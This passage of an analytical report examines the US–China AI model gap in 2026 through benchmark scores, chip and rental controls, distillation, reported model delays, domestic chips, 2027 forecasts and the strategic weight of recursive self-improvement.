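Percentages are even harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% between the best US and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, using another measure, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. A small percentage can hide a large difference if the test is too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%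 on one mathematics contest, but 44% and 78% respectively on a private software test.

### A narrowing gap that widened again

The lag shrank in the first half of 2026. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a comparison of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record.

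Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5. The agencies also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best US models exploited about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, and Kimi K3 exploited none. These results are preliminary and cover only one field, but they are a reason not to interpret the coding result as parity with US models.

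By early December the gap between Chinese and American models had widened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all of the top ten models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked 12th, 18 points behind the leader. In January the gap had been four points.

The January and December gaps aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its index between the two measurements. The index now gives 60% of the weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks in which a model works as an agent, and Chinese models do worse on these. The change over a little more than a month is more useful, with the best US score rising by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

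Even that needs some caution, because EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts another Chinese model only 11 to 12 points behind on the same firm's index. That gap would place the model in the top ten, so the two articles probably use scores from different dates or versions.

The US rule on overseas rental can explain very little of this change, because companies had trained their November models before it took effect. The earlier chip controls and a burst of US releases may each have contributed.

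### The delays of late 2026

The rental rule's effects should appear first in release dates. Reuters reported on 26 November, citing people familiar with the companies, that Z.ai had fallen behind on its next main model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release the model in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

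Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. That would delay Kimi K4 to about mid-2027, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so a complete loss may not happen.

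Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, quotes Lau as saying of the restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China." Part of the extra time may be due to the model's size. Days later, the Hunyuan team said it wanted to build a much bigger model than Hy4, which had come out that month (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*), and a bigger model takes longer to train on the same number of chips.

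AsiaOne reports that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The target is about ten times the power capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025, so even a large cut would leave Alibaba room to grow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to tell how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models.

| Company | Reported effect | Status in early December 2026 |
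|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Has happened |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Possible, according to one unnamed source |
| Moonshot | Twice as long between major releases | Expected only if it loses all overseas computing |
| Tencent | The next Hunyuan takes longer | Expected by the company, with no date |
| Alibaba | A lower data-centre target | Under consideration |

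Only one of these delays has actually occurred, and its main reported cause isn't chips.

### Chips or distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and, if available, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves computing because the developer doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error, which can take many attempts for each problem. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could therefore undercut the chip controls.

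In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Constantin. Better defences at US companies have slowed Moonshot's work, one person told Reuters, and Moonshot has begun using Google and Meta models instead.

In the same report, Reuters attributes Z.ai's delay in part to these defences. The timing supports this, because GLM-5.5 was due in the month the rental rule took effect. The rule could hardly have caused Z.ai to miss that date, though the company may already have been short of chips. The rule is a much more likely cause of any further delay in 2027.

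The two causes also make each other worse. A company that can no longer train on a US model's answers (distillation) needs more computing power to reach the same level, while the rule makes computing power harder to rent. So it would be a mistake to divide a six-month delay into, say, two months for distillation and four for chips, because removing either cause might eliminate most of the delay.

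How much Chinese models owe to distillation is uncertain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit the accusations of distillation against Moonshot. One possible reason is that the public versions of US models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a developer training on their outputs would collect few good answers on that subject. But Moonshot may have put less work into cyber skills than into coding.

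tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic computing, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. On this view a lag of four months could conceal a much longer one that would appear if the American sources dried up. Late 2026 is an early test, since Washington and the US labs are restricting several of those sources at once.

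### What Chinese chips have trained

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which officials had encouraged it to use after the success of R1 that January. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

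Huawei's papers from the same year show that large training runs on Ascends were possible. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the rule of thumb above, that took about three times as many operations as Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V3. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters that uses only a fraction of them for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% of their peak arithmetic speed.

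These papers are consistent with the DeepSeek story. The hardware could do the work, but outside developers couldn't yet rely on it. Huawei's engineers know the chips' faults and can change the underlying software, whereas DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia's chips.

Other developers have made some progress since. In January 2026, Z.ai announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image is a real product, but training it was a much smaller job than training a leading language model. Constantin reports that Z.ai has also switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. But if the rental rule can delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai probably still depends on rented Nvidia chips for at least some of its work.

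In November Wu said that Alibaba's T-Head chips were "already capable of fully supporting" the training of ultra-large models. He was describing the chips' capabilities to investors, and Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the stock market, so his claim is weaker evidence than a finished model and a paper about it. Wu also expected T-Head's production to increase only in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba seems to have trained its most advanced models so far on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

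### Whether the order to buy domestic chips cost time

DeepSeek's R2 is the clearest case in which Chinese state direction delayed a model. DeepSeek had planned to launch it in May 2025 but had not done so by August, which suggests that the direction set it back by at least three months. However, the Financial Times also attributed the delay to slow labelling of the training data, and officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips rather than ordered it to. Three months is therefore a rough estimate of the delay caused by trying to use Ascends.

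Holding H200s at the border has probably cost Chinese companies time too. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would add about 13% to IFP's estimate of Chinese firms' computing power at the end of 2026. How much time that is worth depends on how fast the rest is growing:

| Growth in Chinese firms' computing power, 2027 | Time that 600,000 H200s would save |
|---|---|
| 91% (IFP's projection before the rental rule) | 2.3 months |
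| 52% (no growth in rental) | 3.5 months |
| 30% (no rental) | 5.6 months |

Each figure is the time Chinese firms would otherwise need to add the same computing power, not a delay in any particular model. The figures assume that the firms could find electricity for all the chips. When other sources of chips were growing quickly, Beijing could turn away H200s and lose only a modest amount of time. Now that Washington has restricted rental, the same policy would mean losing more than twice as much time if rental disappears altogether.

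The exception that Chinese officials made for training in July 2026 suggests that they recognised part of this cost.

### Forecasts for 2027

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a late-November CNBC report that scarcer Nvidia chips and defences against distillation could widen the gap through 2027. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be more than twice the four months Epoch AI measured in early 2026, but only slightly longer than the eight months CAISI found in April.

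Slower releases could produce such a lag even if each new model is as close to the US frontier as before. For example, if a company's models are four months behind the frontier at release and it releases one every six months, its lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten, which is three months more.

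This is less serious for China than for any one company because China has many developers. If four equally good companies each release a model once a year, three months apart, China has a new best model every quarter. Gul (2026) emphasises this depth in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasting dozens of Chinese developers with three US leaders. Having many developers protects China well when one company has trouble, but less well against a rule that affects Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba in the same month.

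Those who expect the lag to stay small base their case mostly on efficiency, and Epoch AI's estimates give them some support. Training took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) and, by a more speculative estimate, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 used nearly 16 times as much computing but scored only five points higher, equal to about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. However, some of Moonshot's efficiency may have come from distillation, which would make it harder to repeat.

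Chinese developers are still becoming more efficient. Lau told analysts that Tencent was getting more out of its computing every year, 钛媒体 reports. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap on 23 November, and says that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters. But GLM-5.4 scored 42 points on the Artificial Analysis index at a cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01, according to Huxiu. US developers are also working on efficiency, and they can test more ideas. Efficiency gains therefore keep the lag small only if Chinese developers improve faster than their US rivals or learn of their rivals' improvements quickly.

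The other hope is domestic supply. Lau predicted that the controls would speed up the development of China's chip industry. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts similarly expect the controls to reduce access to chips in the short term but strengthen the incentive to replace them. Even if these predictions are right, China's lag could still be wider in 2027, because new memory lines take years to build. Executives and analysts quoted by AsiaOne say there is no guarantee that domestic technology will narrow the gap with Nvidia over time.

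China's lag behind the US will probably widen in 2027. The rule removes the most important source of computing for training, domestic chips can't replace it within a year, and the gap between the best US and Chinese scores was already growing before the rule had any effect. The main reason for doubt is that similar predictions have a poor record. US leaders were still taking comfort in a lag of six to 12 months when Kimi K3 appeared.

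### Everyday use and the frontier

Many Chinese analysts think it is a mistake to focus on the frontier. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert quoted by Tao, accepts that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for some time, but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate.

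The controls have affected this kind of pace much less. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said that the company saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs inference, and that a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips could handle the work. Alibaba's Wu was less optimistic, suggesting that growth in the company's cloud revenue, 53% in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. Even 30% growth would mean much more AI use each year.

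A good economic argument supports Xiang's view. A factory gains from AI when its staff use it every day, and for most of their tasks a model from six months ago is good enough. A country that puts such models into every office could gain more than one that has the best model but rarely uses it.

The argument is limited because the 700 million includes anyone who has tried a chatbot, which makes it a poor measure of how much useful work the models do. The difference between a leading and a lagging model also matters more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error in 37% of attempts, compared with 5% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. A factory may find the weaker model good enough for answering questions but useless as an agent. Chinese state media also have an incentive to favor the kind of pace on which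 China is doing better.

### Whether a short lead can be decisive

How much the lag matters also depends on recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group describes as a spectrum. AI companies have used models for years to write code and tune chips, but no model yet builds its successor without human help.

US labs are using AI for more of their own research and development. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%, according to Huxiu, and the average OpenAI researcher gets the equivalent of 5.7 working days of labour from AI agents each day, up from half a day.

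Suppose Chinese developers are four months behind when models begin to speed up research. If the pace of research depends only on how good the models are, Chinese developers will go through the same acceleration four months later. The lag stays at four months, but the gap in capability grows because the leader now achieves in four months what used to take a year. A Chinese model four months behind could then be a full generation weaker.

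A shortage of computing power makes this worse for the follower. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and their experiments need more chips. A company with a sixth of the computing power can run roughly a sixth as many of these systems, so its research would speed up less and its lag in calendar time would grow too. Export controls would then slow Chinese developers most when slowing them mattered most. This reasoning supports the case that Anthropic and others make for strict controls. They also argue that US companies can slow down for safety only if China slows as well.

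Jensen Huang's view that self-improvement is an ordinary step is easier to defend if ideas spread quickly, since a Chinese developer that learns of a discovery within weeks needn't repeat the research behind it. The same is true if research has bottlenecks that more AI researchers can't remove, such as long training runs, slow physical tests or chip factory construction. A lead of a few months would then bring some profit and prestige, and the follower would catch up as usual.

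The disagreement is over whether a country could do something irreversible during a lead of a few months, such as gaining a lasting military advantage or improving its models so fast that no follower could catch up. The capability lags measured up to 2026 can't resolve this, because nobody has observed fully self-improving AI. They were measured while people still did most of the research and Chinese developers could rent American chips and copy American models' answers.
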